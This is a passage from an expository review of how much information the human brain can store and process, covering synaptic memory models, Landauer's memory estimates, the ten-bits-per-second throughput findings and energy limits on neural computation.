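Even 2 bits is hard to reach in practice. At the limit, some sums are barely on the right side of zero, so a small error in the input can change the answer. *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) describes how Gardner allowed for this by requiring a safety margin. With a margin of one standard deviation of the sum, her formula gives about 0.52 bits per synapse instead of 2. Her calculation shows that suitable strengths exist, but not how to find them. For continuous synapses, a learning rule from the 1950s, the perceptron rule, will always find them, but it has to go through the whole set of patterns repeatedly, whereas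 people often remember things they have experienced once.

### When learning never stops

Hopfield's and Willshaw's networks both fail if they keep learning. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* notes that storing even a few patterns over the limit can leave a Hopfield network unable to recall any of them. In Willshaw's network, synapses keep switching on until all are on and none carries information.

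Hopfield's rule also lets synaptic strengths grow without limit, which real synapses cannot do. According to Fusi (2021), *Memory capacity of neural network models*, the importance of this difference became clear in the early 1990s, when a project led by the physicist Daniel Amit tried to build a memory network as an electronic chip. New memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the chip could store practically nothing. Amit and Fusi explained the problem in 1994, and Fusi and Larry Abbott extended the analysis in 2007.

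Suppose that synapses have two strengths, and that each new memory sets each synapse to the strength it needs with probability q. The memory's signal is then q at first, and every later memory multiplies it by 1 − q. Other memories add noise of about 1/√N across N synapses. After t further memories, the ratio of signal to noise is

q × √N × (1 − q)^t

and the memory is lost once this falls to about 1. With 10^14 synapses and q = 0.5, that happens after only 22 further memories. Synapses that change less readily keep memories for longer. The best value of q is about 2.7/√N, which gives a lifetime of about 3.7 million memories, but even a brand-new memory then has a signal only 2.7 times the noise. Capacity therefore grows as the logarithm of N if synapses learn quickly, and as the square root of N if they learn slowly. Having more sizes doesn't change this much. According to Fusi, m sizes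 multiply the logarithmic capacity by at most m². For 24 sizes, that would raise 22 memories to fewer than 13,000.

Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Shannon Information Capacity of Discrete Synapses*, calculated how much overwriting limits storage, in bits. They modeled a single neuron with n inputs that keeps storing new patterns and must tell stored patterns from new ones. Each pattern can contribute at most one bit, for whether the neuron has seen it. For synapses with two possible sizes and patterns with half the inputs active, the learning rule that stores the most information holds about 0.15/√n bits per synapse when n is large. That is 0.0018 bits per synapse for a neuron with 7,000 synapses. Adding more possible sizes increases the amount proportionally at first, but the gain soon levels off.

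These numbers are so low partly because of the task. Even synapses with unlimited strengths hold only 0.11 bits each on this measure. Willshaw's synapses also hold 0.11 bits under favourable conditions, but they hold 0.69 bits when the task is to reproduce a whole pattern.

A synapse can do much better if it has internal states that can differ even when its strength is the same. In the cascade model, which Fusi, Patrick Drew and Abbott published in 2005, a synapse has two strengths, but each time an experience would set it to the strength it already has, it can move to a state that is harder to reverse. New memories then start with a signal-to-noise ratio that grows as √N, and they last for about √N further memories. Subhaneil Lahiri and Surya Ganguli later showed that with any synapse that has two strengths and M internal states, however those states connect, memories cannot last for more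 than about M√N further memories.

Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, got close to a capacity proportional to N. They compare a synapse to a row of beakers joined by tubes, with the beakers getting larger and the tubes narrower along the row. The level in the first beaker represents the strength of the synapse. Strengthening the synapse adds liquid to this beaker, and weakening it removes liquid. The change spreads slowly along the row, and the large beakers at the far end push the first back towards its older level. A memory's signal then fades as 1/√t, and the number of memories grows as N/log N. The beakers stand for chemical processes in the synapse, and the model still works when each beaker has only a few dozen possible levels. But it loses much of its capacity if strengthening and weakening do not cancel out on average.

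Specifying the state of one synapse with 12 beakers of 35 levels each would take up to 62 bits. An electron microscope would not show most of this information, since only the first beaker sets the synapse's strength. So the model has a higher retrievable capacity partly because it assumes a much higher structural capacity than spine sizes suggest.

Benna and Fusi calculate that in a human brain with 10^14 synapses, their model could have almost 10^7 times the capacity of the earlier √N models. That is probably far too optimistic, because it assumes that an ideal observer can read all the synapses and that they all change independently. Benna and Fusi acknowledge that a neuron can read only its own synapses, and that in a fully connected network the number of independent synapses is closer to the number of neurons than to the number of connections. For a neuron with 7,000 synapses, going from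 √N to N increases capacity at most 84 times. They also count memories rather than bits, so their result cannot be converted directly into bits per synapse.

### Moving synapses

Learning can also change the wiring. In Willshaw's network, synapses that are still off after learning do nothing, so the network can remove them without losing memories. If a fraction p of the synapses are on, each remaining synapse then stores log₂(1/p) × ln(1/(1 − p)) / p bits. That is 1.4 bits with half the synapses on and 3.5 with a tenth on. Knoblauch, Palm and Sommer (2010), in *Memory Capacities for Synaptic and Structural Plasticity*, showed that the number of bits per remaining synapse can grow with the logarithm of the network's size. Pruning stores the same memories, or somewhat fewer, in far fewer synapses without adding information. This matters to a brain because synapses take up space and use energy.

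*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* simulates a process that could continue throughout life, whereas an adult brain cannot start fully connected and prune only once. The network removes synapses that serve no memory and grows the same number of new ones at random places. A new synapse stabilises if it joins two neurons that a memory links, so over many rounds synapses accumulate between such neurons. The network has to reactivate the memories repeatedly during this time, perhaps through the hippocampus replaying recent experiences to the cortex.

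How much this adds depends on how many places a synapse could move to. If p equals Stepanyants and colleagues' filling fraction of 0.26, the formula gives 2.3 bits per synapse, compared with 3.2 from counting the possible patterns. The 2.3-bit figure applies to an ideal case in which every pair of neurons could connect, and real networks would store less.

### Measuring the synapses directly

All these estimates of what the synapses hold are based on what a network can recall or recognise. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (Fan and Mysore, 2024) instead calculates the mutual information between the stored patterns and the synapses. The network's connection strengths are sums of products, much like Hopfield's, but its neural activity varies continuously. Recall cannot add information about the patterns, so this measure is an upper bound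 on what any method could recover from this network.

They found that n synapses together hold information proportional to n^1.1, slightly more than the sum of what each holds alone. A network of d neurons has about d²/2 connections, so its information would grow as d^2.2. Storing one pattern takes information proportional to d, so the network could store about d^1.2 patterns, whereas Hopfield's limit grows only as d.

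The evidence for the extra 0.1 is weak. The two fitted exponents were 1.07 and 1.05, and both 95% confidence intervals include 1, the value at which combining synapses gives no extra information. A separate test did find that average information per synapse rises with group size, but the largest groups had 20 synapses. The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because the synapses cannot hold more information about the patterns than the patterns contain.

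### Totals for 10^14 synapses

| Model | Bits per synapse | Total bits | Terabytes | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable sizes, read by an ideal observer | 4.6 | 4.6 × 10^14 | 58 | No learning rule |
| Willshaw with pruning, 26% of places filled | 2.3 | 2.3 × 10^14 | 28 | One rule, ideal case |
| Gardner, continuous strengths | 2 | 2 × 10^14 | 25 | Any rule |
| Krauth and Mézard, two strengths | 0.83 | 8.3 × 10^13 | 10 | Any rule |
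| Willshaw | 0.69 | 6.9 × 10^13 | 8.6 | One rule, ideal case |
| Hopfield | 0.138 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 1.7 | One rule |
| Recognition, unlimited strengths | 0.11 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 1.4 | Best local rule |
| Recognition with overwriting, two strengths, 7,000 inputs | 0.0018 | 1.8 × 10^11 | 0.02 | Best rule for simple synapses |

A whole-brain count of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses would double or triple each total. "Any rule" means any learning rule for a unit that adds up its inputs, with fixed wiring and random patterns in which half the neurons are active. A neuron whose branches process signals separately might exceed those limits. The totals assume that the brain consists of many separate units or networks, each working at full capacity and storing different information.

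Nearly all the models use random memories, which have nothing in common. Because everyday experiences overlap a great deal, a brain that stores only what is new about each one could remember many more of them with the same number of bits.

### The brain's own rule

Neuroscientists know only parts of the learning rule that the brain uses. In *Soft-bound Synaptic Plasticity Increases Storage Capacity*, van Rossum, Shippi and Barrett point to experiments in which weak synapses strengthened more easily than strong ones, and find that this difference raises capacity. In the simple models, capacity still grows only with the logarithm of the number of synapses.

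There is better evidence that synapses store changes in stages. Fusi describes a hypothesis called synaptic tagging and capture, which accounts for several experiments on lasting changes in strength. Activity first strengthens a synapse and leaves a temporary chemical tag on it. The change becomes stable only after the cell makes certain proteins and the tagged synapse captures them. Models need at least three interacting variables per synapse to reproduce these results. In other experiments, synapses became harder to weaken after a long series of strengthenings, as both the cascade and beaker models predict.

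The lowest figure in the table, which assumes synapses without hidden stages, is therefore a poor guide to the brain. *An attractor neural network architecture with an ultra high information capacity* reports that a theory of optimal storage predicts the distribution of synaptic strengths found in Purkinje cells. This suggests that at least one type of neuron may work close to a limit like Gardner's, at the high end of the range. A retrievable capacity of 10^13 to 2 × 10^14 bits thus seems plausible for 10^14 synapses, but this is a guess while the learning rule is unknown.

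Benna and Fusi propose to test their model by strengthening and weakening a single synapse at random at least 1,000 times and tracking how long its strength stays correlated with earlier values. If their model is right, the correlation should fall in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time. In models with faster forgetting, it would drop much more steeply.

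## How much information people take in and remember

Psychologists can estimate how much people remember without knowing which learning rule the brain uses. They test people's memory of things read, seen or heard, and work out how much information the correct answers require. This estimate, the functional memory content, is the number of bits a person has demonstrably learned and kept. It is at least ten thousand times smaller than the structural capacity.

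### Landauer's estimate

The psychologist Thomas Landauer made the best-known estimate in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986). He used several methods, some based on the rates at which people gain and lose information in long-term memory, and others based on how much information people would need to store to perform as well as they do on tasks that depend on memory. The results were all around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes.

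Warren Smith goes through one of the calculations in *Information content of human intelligence and life* (2006).

1. People guessed words that were missing at random from a passage. They got 48% right if the passage was new to them and 63% right if they had already read it in full.
2. Landauer took log₂(63/48), or about 0.4 bits, as the amount they remembered per word.
3. At their reading speed, this came to 1.2 bits per second. A similar calculation for pictures gave 2.3 bits per second.
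4. Seventy years of 16-hour days contain about 1.5 × 10^9 waking seconds. Learning 2 bits in each of them would add up to 2.9 × 10^9 bits.
5. People also forget. Landauer estimated that memory loses about a billionth of its content each second, though he was uneasy about how crude this figure was.

If a person learns r bits per second and loses a fraction λ of the total per second, the amount left after T seconds is

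(r/λ) × (1 − e^(−λT))

With r = 2, λ = 10^-9 and only waking time counted, a person would retain 1.5 × 10^9 bits after 70 years. At these rates, the total could never exceed 2 × 10^9 bits, however long the person lived, because at that point forgetting would cancel out learning.

Landauer also analysed experiments with music, sentences and nonsense syllables. According to Foresight Update, many of the tests were true/false or multiple-choice, so even a vague memory could affect the results. People who had never seen the material often took the same test to measure the effect of guessing. People remembered close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material.

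Landauer's other methods did not depend on rates. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes one that treats each remembered picture as a random string of bits. If the strings are too short, a new picture will often match an old one by chance, and the person will wrongly recognise it. Landauer could therefore estimate the length of the strings from how accurately people recognised pictures, and his range was 10 to 14 bits per item. He also used a dictionary to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and allowed 30 to 50 bits for each word.

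Smith thinks the reading calculation gives too low a figure because it converts an average success rate into bits. Suppose a reader can work out half the missing words for certain, while each of the others could be any of 64 equally likely words. The reader will get about half right, which the calculation converts to 1 bit of uncertainty per word, but the true average is 3 bits. The objection is sound, but Smith's own total of 10^10 bits is also rough because he scaled up Landauer's figures instead of running new tests. Landauer's total is probably right to within a factor of ten for the kinds of memory he tested, which did not include physical skills such as riding a bicycle.

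A dispute followed in the same journal, *Cognitive Science*. Hunter's reply, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), opens by calling Landauer's estimate "deeply flawed", although Smith complains that Hunter misses the errors in the information theory. Landauer's answer is the title of his response, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). His figure is therefore only a lower bound on what the brain can hold.

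Later writers have blurred the difference between estimates of what people remember and estimates based on counting synapses. For example, the university lecture slides *Long-Term Memory* credit Landauer's 1986 paper with an estimate of 10^12 to 10^15 bits, which is typical of synapse-based estimates and at least a thousand times higher than his own figure.

Landauer compared his total with the brain's hardware and suggested that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more capacity than it needs to store them. Smith interprets the same surplus as a sign of very inefficient coding. Both explanations could be partly right. Spare synapses would help with recall, since memories interfere less in a network that is far from full, but no one has shown that they make recall more creative.

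### Knowledge of a language

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much an English-speaking adult has learned about English. For each part of the language, they subtracted the learner's remaining uncertainty from the uncertainty of someone who knows nothing about it.

| Part of the language | Best guess, in bits |
|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 |
| Sound sequences of 40,000 words and idioms | 400,000 |
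| Meanings of those words and idioms | 12,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 80,000 |
| Grammar | 697 |
| **Total** | **about 12.5 million (1.6 megabytes)** |

Word meanings make up nearly all of the total and are the hardest part to measure. Mollica and Piantadosi represent the meaning of a word as a small cloud in a space with 300 dimensions. Learning the word narrows the possibilities from the whole space to that cloud, which they estimate takes about 1 bit per dimension, or 300 bits per word.

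Their formula seems to contain an error. Halving the width of a bell-shaped distribution lowers its entropy by 1 bit, but the formula gives half a bit. Correcting it would double the figure for meanings and bring the total to about 3 megabytes. This change is small compared with the range of their estimates for the total, from 0.8 million to 41 million bits.

The estimate of 12.5 million bits also has to fit within what people hear and read. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite a range of 30 million to 400 million words by age 20. At about 5 bits per word, that is 1.5 × 10^8 to 2 × 10^9 bits, so the estimate would be between 0.6% and 8% of the intake. Spread over 18 years, 12.5 million bits is about 1,900 bits a day.

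### Ten bits per second

In the 1950s, psychologists began to treat people as communication channels of the kind Shannon had analysed. George Miller reviewed experiments in which listeners could reliably identify only about six tones by pitch, or 2.5 bits per tone. William Hick measured how fast people process information by having them respond to whichever of two to ten lamps lit up. Their reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment and found a constant rate of about 5 bits per second. Paul Fitts had people move their arms rapidly between targets, and they reached 10 to 12 bits per second in all four tasks.

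Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister brought together measurements from about seventy years of such research in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They define a task, list the actions that affect it, and calculate the mutual information between the person's actions and the context (the task and the person's earlier actions).

A fast typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry 4.8 bits and the typist would produce 48 bits per second. But English is predictable. In 1951, Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text until they got it right. The fewer guesses they needed, the less information each letter added. He calculated that English has an entropy of about 1 bit per character, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. In an interview with The Transmitter,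 Meister described this as choosing among roughly 1,000 strings of letters that the typist could produce in the next second.

Thomas Cover and Roger King later had people bet on the next letter and estimated 1.3 bits per character, which would raise the typist's rate to 13 bits per second. These estimates count no information for letters that anyone could have guessed. In support of this, Zheng and Meister point out that expert typists slow down sharply when typing random characters, so their usual speed depends on predictability.

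Memory contests avoid the problem of predictability because the material is random. In 2018, the record for memorising a shuffled deck of cards was 12.74 seconds. A deck has 52! possible orders, about 2^226, so memorising one means taking in about 226 bits, at a rate of 17.7 bits per second. The player had to remember the order until recall began, five minutes after the deck first appeared.

The table gives the main results that Zheng and Meister collected.

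| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Responding to one of several lamps | about 5 |
| Tetris, top players | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the arms between targets | 10 to 12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
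| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects, over half a second | 30 to 50 |

"Ten bits per second" is therefore a round number for results that differ by a factor of ten. Some of this spread comes from differences in method. Speaking appears three times as fast as listening, although listeners generally keep up with speakers. The speech figure includes much of the redundancy of language, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge, while the listening figure uses Shannon's 1 bit per character. The reading figure is based on 28 to 45 characters a second, but Xie and Alanwar give an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, or only about 20 characters a second.

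Other tasks give lower rates. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* reports 3 to 4 bits per second for cognitive control, the ability to direct one's thoughts and actions towards a goal.

### The gap between input and behaviour

The senses take in information much faster than any of these rates. Each of the eye's 6 million cones, the cells that detect colour, can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 × 10^9 for one eye. The gap is smaller at the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, each carrying up to 50 pulses a second at about 2 bits per pulse, so its capacity is at most 10^8 bits per second. Xie and Alanwar cite a lower estimate of 10^7, which researchers scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas. Even compared with this estimate, behaviour is at least several hundred thousand times slower.

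Zheng and Meister do not know why. Slow neurons can't be the whole reason, since a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second. Simple decisions also don't seem to need many neurons. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces many findings about how monkeys make such decisions, and hundreds of these circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Yet people seem to follow only one line of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. No one can yet calculate the limit on throughput from the number of neurons or synapses.

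### A lifetime's intake

A century is 3.16 × 10^9 seconds. At 10 bits per second, without sleep, a person would take in

10 × 3.16 × 10^9 ≈ 3.2 × 10^10 bits

or just under 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister describe this as learning at the pace of a card-memory champion, but the champion's 17.7 bits per second would actually give 7 gigabytes. They add at most 0.8 gigabytes for what the genome could specify about the brain, and compare the total of about 5 gigabytes with a structural capacity of 50 terabytes, which is 10,000 times larger. With the roughly 10^15 bits that better synapse counts suggest, the ratio would be about 25,000.

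This total is about twenty times what remains in Landauer's calculation after 70 years, because Zheng and Meister assume a rate five times higher, no sleep, thirty more years of life and no forgetting. The two estimates are compatible, since Landauer's is of what people keep and Zheng and Meister's is a generous allowance for what people could take in.

Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, repeats both the 4-gigabyte and 50-terabyte figures and infers that the brain must interleave different memories on a massive scale. That doesn't follow, because memories don't have to be interleaved in a nearly empty store, though a brain might interleave them for other reasons, such as to help them survive the loss of cells.

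### What the rate leaves out

The clearest omission is the control of the body. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". In 2025, he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought, but unconscious control of movement uses most of the neurons in the nervous system and accounts for most of a person's throughput.

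Matt Angle estimates the information rate of human posture in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an essay on the website of Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in high rates. He describes the body as 14 groups of joints, each in one of 10 positions, and updates the description 10 times a second, which takes 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. This calculation treats every combination of positions as equally likely at each update. But joints move together, and their current positions mostly predict their positions a tenth of a second later, so the entropy of real posture must be much lower.

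In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) defends the low figure as a measure of high-level choices. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times a second which face to turn. Each turn also requires grip, balance, touch and the coordination of many muscles, but these all serve the same decision, which is all the measure counts. Jiang adds that all existing estimates come from people acting through their natural bodies, so the brain might form plans faster than those estimates show.

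Blindfolded cube solving provides some evidence against such a stream. The player first studies the cube and then solves it without looking. In one record of 12.78 seconds, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds, nearly as long as the solving. If slow hands were the main obstacle, inspection should take much less time. But the player also has to memorise the cube during inspection, so the result limits perception and memory together and is only weak evidence of how fast plans form.

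**Unconscious learning** is a bigger problem for estimating the lifetime total, since people might store much that they never notice. Zheng and Meister consider kittens that experimenters raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw edge orientations spanning only about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly reorganised to match. Even complete adaptation would have amounted to learning only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The same statistics apply everywhere in the visual field, so the brain needs to learn them only once.

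Xie and Alanwar note that babies can distinguish foreign speech sounds at six months but lose most of this ability by twelve months, without any deliberate study. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an adult's knowledge of speech sounds totals between 375 and 1,500 bits.

These examples show that unconscious learning can change a brain considerably while adding very little information. Other kinds of unconscious learning, most obviously physical skills, may add more. But even if a person learned and kept all of Angle's 465 bits per second for a century, the total would be 1.5 × 10^12 bits, still several hundred times less than the structural capacity.

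People with supposedly photographic memories might also break the limit. The most striking case is a woman known as Elizabeth, whom researchers tested around 1970. She looked at a pattern of 10,000 random dots with one eye and, up to three days later, combined her memory of it with a second pattern shown to the other eye to see a hidden shape. Zheng and Meister put her rate at about 100 bits per second but doubt the result because no one has reported another case. Smith adds that she also did this with a million dots after viewing them for nine minutes. At one bit per dot, remembering every dot would require about 1,900 bits per second, but the shapes were simple, and he notes that 1% of the dots might have been enough. That would be about 19 bits per second, close to the card champion's rate.

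### What counts as a different action

Throughput also depends on which differences in behaviour count. Zheng and Meister ask whether to record the movement of someone scratching a toe in centimetres or in microns. Finer measurement gives higher entropy, and the appropriate precision depends on the task rather than on the movement itself. For copying a manuscript, it makes no difference whether a key press lasts 91 or 92 milliseconds. For a pianist, small variations in timing and force are part of the performance, so the same finger movements would carry more bits. Zheng and Meister leave out activities such as dancing and dreaming, for which they think a rate would be hard to define.

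Estimates of how much people perceive also depend on what is counted. Knight counts each distinguishable moment of experience as 200,000 bits and assumes 15 such moments a second, which gives 3 million bits per second. This is 300,000 times the throughput that Zheng and Meister find. The two figures are compatible because Knight counts everything a person could tell apart, while Zheng and Meister count only what a person uses for a task. However, tests of what people can report or do afterwards support only Zheng and Meister's figure.

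Even when the task is fixed, throughput does not measure how well a person chooses. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. Choosing one takes at most log₂ 35, or 5.1 bits, and a player who thinks for three minutes therefore produces

5.1/180 ≈ 0.03 bits per second

The figure is the same for a novice and a world champion. It is also far below the typist's rate, though few people would say that typing takes more intelligence than chess. A player who reliably picked the worst move in every position could have the same throughput as one who reliably picked the best, and the difference would show only in the results of their games. Similarly, the two-bit device conveys as much about its input when it inverts it as when it copies it.

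## Whether energy, signal speed and size leave room for a better brain

Estimates of storage and throughput describe existing brains, but some researchers have also asked whether a much better brain is possible. A few have concluded that the human brain is already close to the best its materials allow. This could mean three things, and the evidence for each is very different: the brain could be near the limit that physics sets for any device, the limit for a device built from neurons, or the limit of what evolution could have produced.

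### What neurons allow

In *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, a paper from the 1990s, Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick conclude that the human brain is within 10 to 20% of its absolute maximum.

They treat the brain as a control system that has to compare each incoming signal with everything in its memory as quickly as possible, and they count every synapse as a memory element. A signal loses time at synapses, which take about 2 milliseconds each to cross, and along axons, where it travels at about 10 metres per second. If each element connects to I others, a signal can reach I elements in one step, I² in two steps, and so on. The number of steps it needs to reach all M elements is therefore

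P = log M / log I

More connections mean fewer steps, but they take up space. The volume of the brain grows with the number of paths, I × M/2, so the distance across it grows with the cube root of that number. Cochrane and colleagues compare three cases with M = 10^15.

| Connections per element | Steps | Time at synapses | Brain diameter | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 ms | 1.25 cm | 1 ms |
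| 10,000 (human) | 4 | 10 ms | 10 cm | 10 ms |
| 10^15 (everything to everything) | 1 | 2 ms | 100 m | 10,000 ms |

The diameters don't quite follow from the formula. If a brain with 10,000 connections per element is 10 cm across, the other two should be about 0.6 cm and 460 m. Both would still be much slower than the human brain.

Cochrane and colleagues argue that the best design makes the two delays equal, and that this explains why neurons have about 10,000 connections each. But equal delays do not give the shortest total. With the same speeds and without rounding the steps, the total is 17.5 ms at 10,000 connections, 14.6 ms at 1,000 and 17.2 ms at 100. Connectivity can therefore vary a hundredfold with little effect on speed, and the human value is not quite the fastest.

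Thicker axons carry signals faster but also make the brain bigger, so signals have farther to travel. Cochrane and colleagues calculate that doubling the signal speed would quadruple the brain's volume and make it only about 25% faster overall. This assumes that speed rises in proportion to an axon's diameter, which is roughly true of axons with an insulating sheath. But elsewhere the paper gives a square-root rule, under which an axon must be four times as thick to carry signals twice as fast. *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences* uses the same rule for circuits in the cortex. Under that rule, quadrupling the volume would make the brain about 11% slower.

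A bigger brain also needs a larger share of its volume for blood vessels. Blood fills about a fourteenth of the human brain, and this share doubles each time the brain's radius doubles. After allowing for the extra vessels, Cochrane and colleagues estimate a 15% gain for a brain of two or four times the present volume, and a 12% loss at eight times. Heat is a much weaker constraint, even with their assumption that the brain produces 50 watts, more than twice the usual estimate.

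The paper gives two figures for how far the human brain falls short of the optimum. In a plot of processing speed, the human brain is 20 to 30% below the best design, which has about twice the volume. The conclusion gives 10 to 20%, relative to the maximum a brain could reach before people suffered "anatomical and/or mental deficiencies". The smaller gap may allow for the risk that sudden head movements would injure a larger brain. The paper does not calculate that risk, so the 10 to 20% is best treated as a judgement.

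More importantly, these are percentages of intelligence only because of how Cochrane and colleagues define it. For them, an intelligent system compares its present situation with memories of past ones, and its intelligence increases with how much memory it can access per unit of time and how much information it takes in. They note that this definition doesn't account for whether the system uses "smart algorithms". Someone looking for a name in an alphabetical list of 10^14 entries needs at most 47 comparisons, because each can rule out half of the remaining entries. A system that checked all 10^14 entries in the same time would count as far more intelligent, although it would find the same name. The paper therefore gives some reason to think that a brain made of neurons could not consult its memory much faster, but it sets no limit on how well a brain could use what it finds.

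Noise sets a firmer limit on how small the parts can be. Neurons produce pulses by opening ion channels, protein valves that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. Heat alone can open or shut a channel, so a neuron needs many of them to send a reliable signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, when a single channel opening by accident can set off a pulse. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already send about six accidental pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100. Evolution therefore could not fit in many more neurons just by shrinking their axons.

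**Energy** limits how far pulses can travel. The limit of 2 × 10^15 one-millimetre jumps per second comes from Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*. An insulated axon has a gap in its sheath about every millimetre, and the pulse jumps from gap to gap. Merkle treats each gap and the stretch of axon next to it as a capacitor, a device that stores charge, with a capacitance of 9 × 10^-13 farads. A pulse discharges it from 0.11 volts, which uses

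½ × 0.11² × 9 × 10^-13 ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

He assumes that only 10 of the brain's 25 watts do useful work.

Merkle also equates one jump with about one synaptic operation. A person can recognise an image in 100 milliseconds. In that time a signal can cross at most 100 synapses in a row and travels about 100 millimetres, which gives at most about one synapse per millimetre. But this counts only the synapses along a single route, and a pulse also spreads through an axon's branches to thousands of others. In the mouse cortex, a millimetre of axon has about 220 synaptic sites. The limit on distance is therefore much more reliable than the limit on synaptic operations.

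Merkle's other estimate, 10^15 synapses each receiving 10 pulses a second, gives 10^16 operations a second, five times what his energy limit allows. Both inputs are probably too high. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on the computing power needed to match the brain, Joseph Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 pulses a second. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, that comes to at most 3.2 × 10^14 operations a second.

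### What physics allows

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer (not the psychologist who estimated human memory) argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A bit can be 0 or 1 before erasure but is always 0 afterwards, so the device has fewer possible states than before. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total disorder to fall, so the surroundings must become more disordered, which means that the device must release heat. The minimum is kT ln 2 joules per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature this is

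1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

A brain running on 20 watts could therefore erase at most 20/(3 × 10^-21), or about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert accepted this as a rough first calculation but said that a rigorous version would take a large research project. Landauer's formula applies to a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and is in contact with surroundings at a single temperature, whereas a brain constantly takes in new information and its parts differ in temperature.

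A device can also compute without erasing anything, so a limit on erasures is not quite a limit on computation. For example, a device that multiplies two numbers and keeps the product and one of the numbers can usually work out the other, so it has erased nothing. Open Philanthropy's report concludes that, in principle, even very complicated calculations might need few erasures. Wolpert disagrees, because a device that saves its intermediate results has to erase them before it can start again. On either view, the brain could be far below the limit, and Wolpert expects that it is. According to notes published by Open Philanthropy, another physicist, Jared Kaplan, compared using Landauer's principle this way to using the world's population to estimate an upper limit on fraudulent votes in a US presidential election.

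Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014), in *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, work through the cost for a simple neuron.

1. The neuron sends a pulse once incoming signals have raised its voltage by 16 millivolts, and then resets.
2. Charging its membrane over this range takes about 2.7 × 10^-13 joules.
3. If each pulse carries 6 bits, the cost is 4.5 × 10^-14 joules per bit, roughly 16 million times Landauer's minimum.
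4. Including leakage and the signals that hold the neuron back makes the cost about 100 times higher still.

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimate that computation uses about 10^8 times as much energy as the physical optimum. A preprint of the study, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. These figures depend on how one divides up the brain's energy use. An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), gave 0.2 watts for computation and a communication-to-computation ratio of just over 20, but a factor of two makes little difference to a gap of 10^8.

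The brain spends most of its energy on communication, but this does not make it badly designed, because computers can also use far more energy moving data than computing with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites hardware figures showing that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take roughly 64,000 times as much.

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as computation. Levy and colleagues point out that a typical synaptic signal has shrunk to about 3 microvolts by the time it reaches the place where the pulse starts, slightly less than the random variation from heat there. They argue that if computation means only the final step, when the last few signals push the neuron over its threshold, it uses close to Landauer's minimum energy. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex*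 (2020) counts even single events inside ion channels as operations. On this count, the cortex performs over 1.2 × 10^21 operations a second at the limit of efficiency. That seems a poor measure of useful computation, because individual channels are so unreliable that a neuron depends on large numbers of them acting together.

### The dispute over brain efficiency

Jacob Cannell's online essay made the most detailed case that the brain is near a physical limit. He argued that the brain's energy efficiency is within about a factor of ten of the best possible for a conventional computer of its size. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had put the gap at about a factor of a million. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, quotes Cannell's main objections to Yudkowsky's figure, which are that sending signals uses more energy than processing them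 and that a synapse does something closer to multiplication than to flipping a switch.

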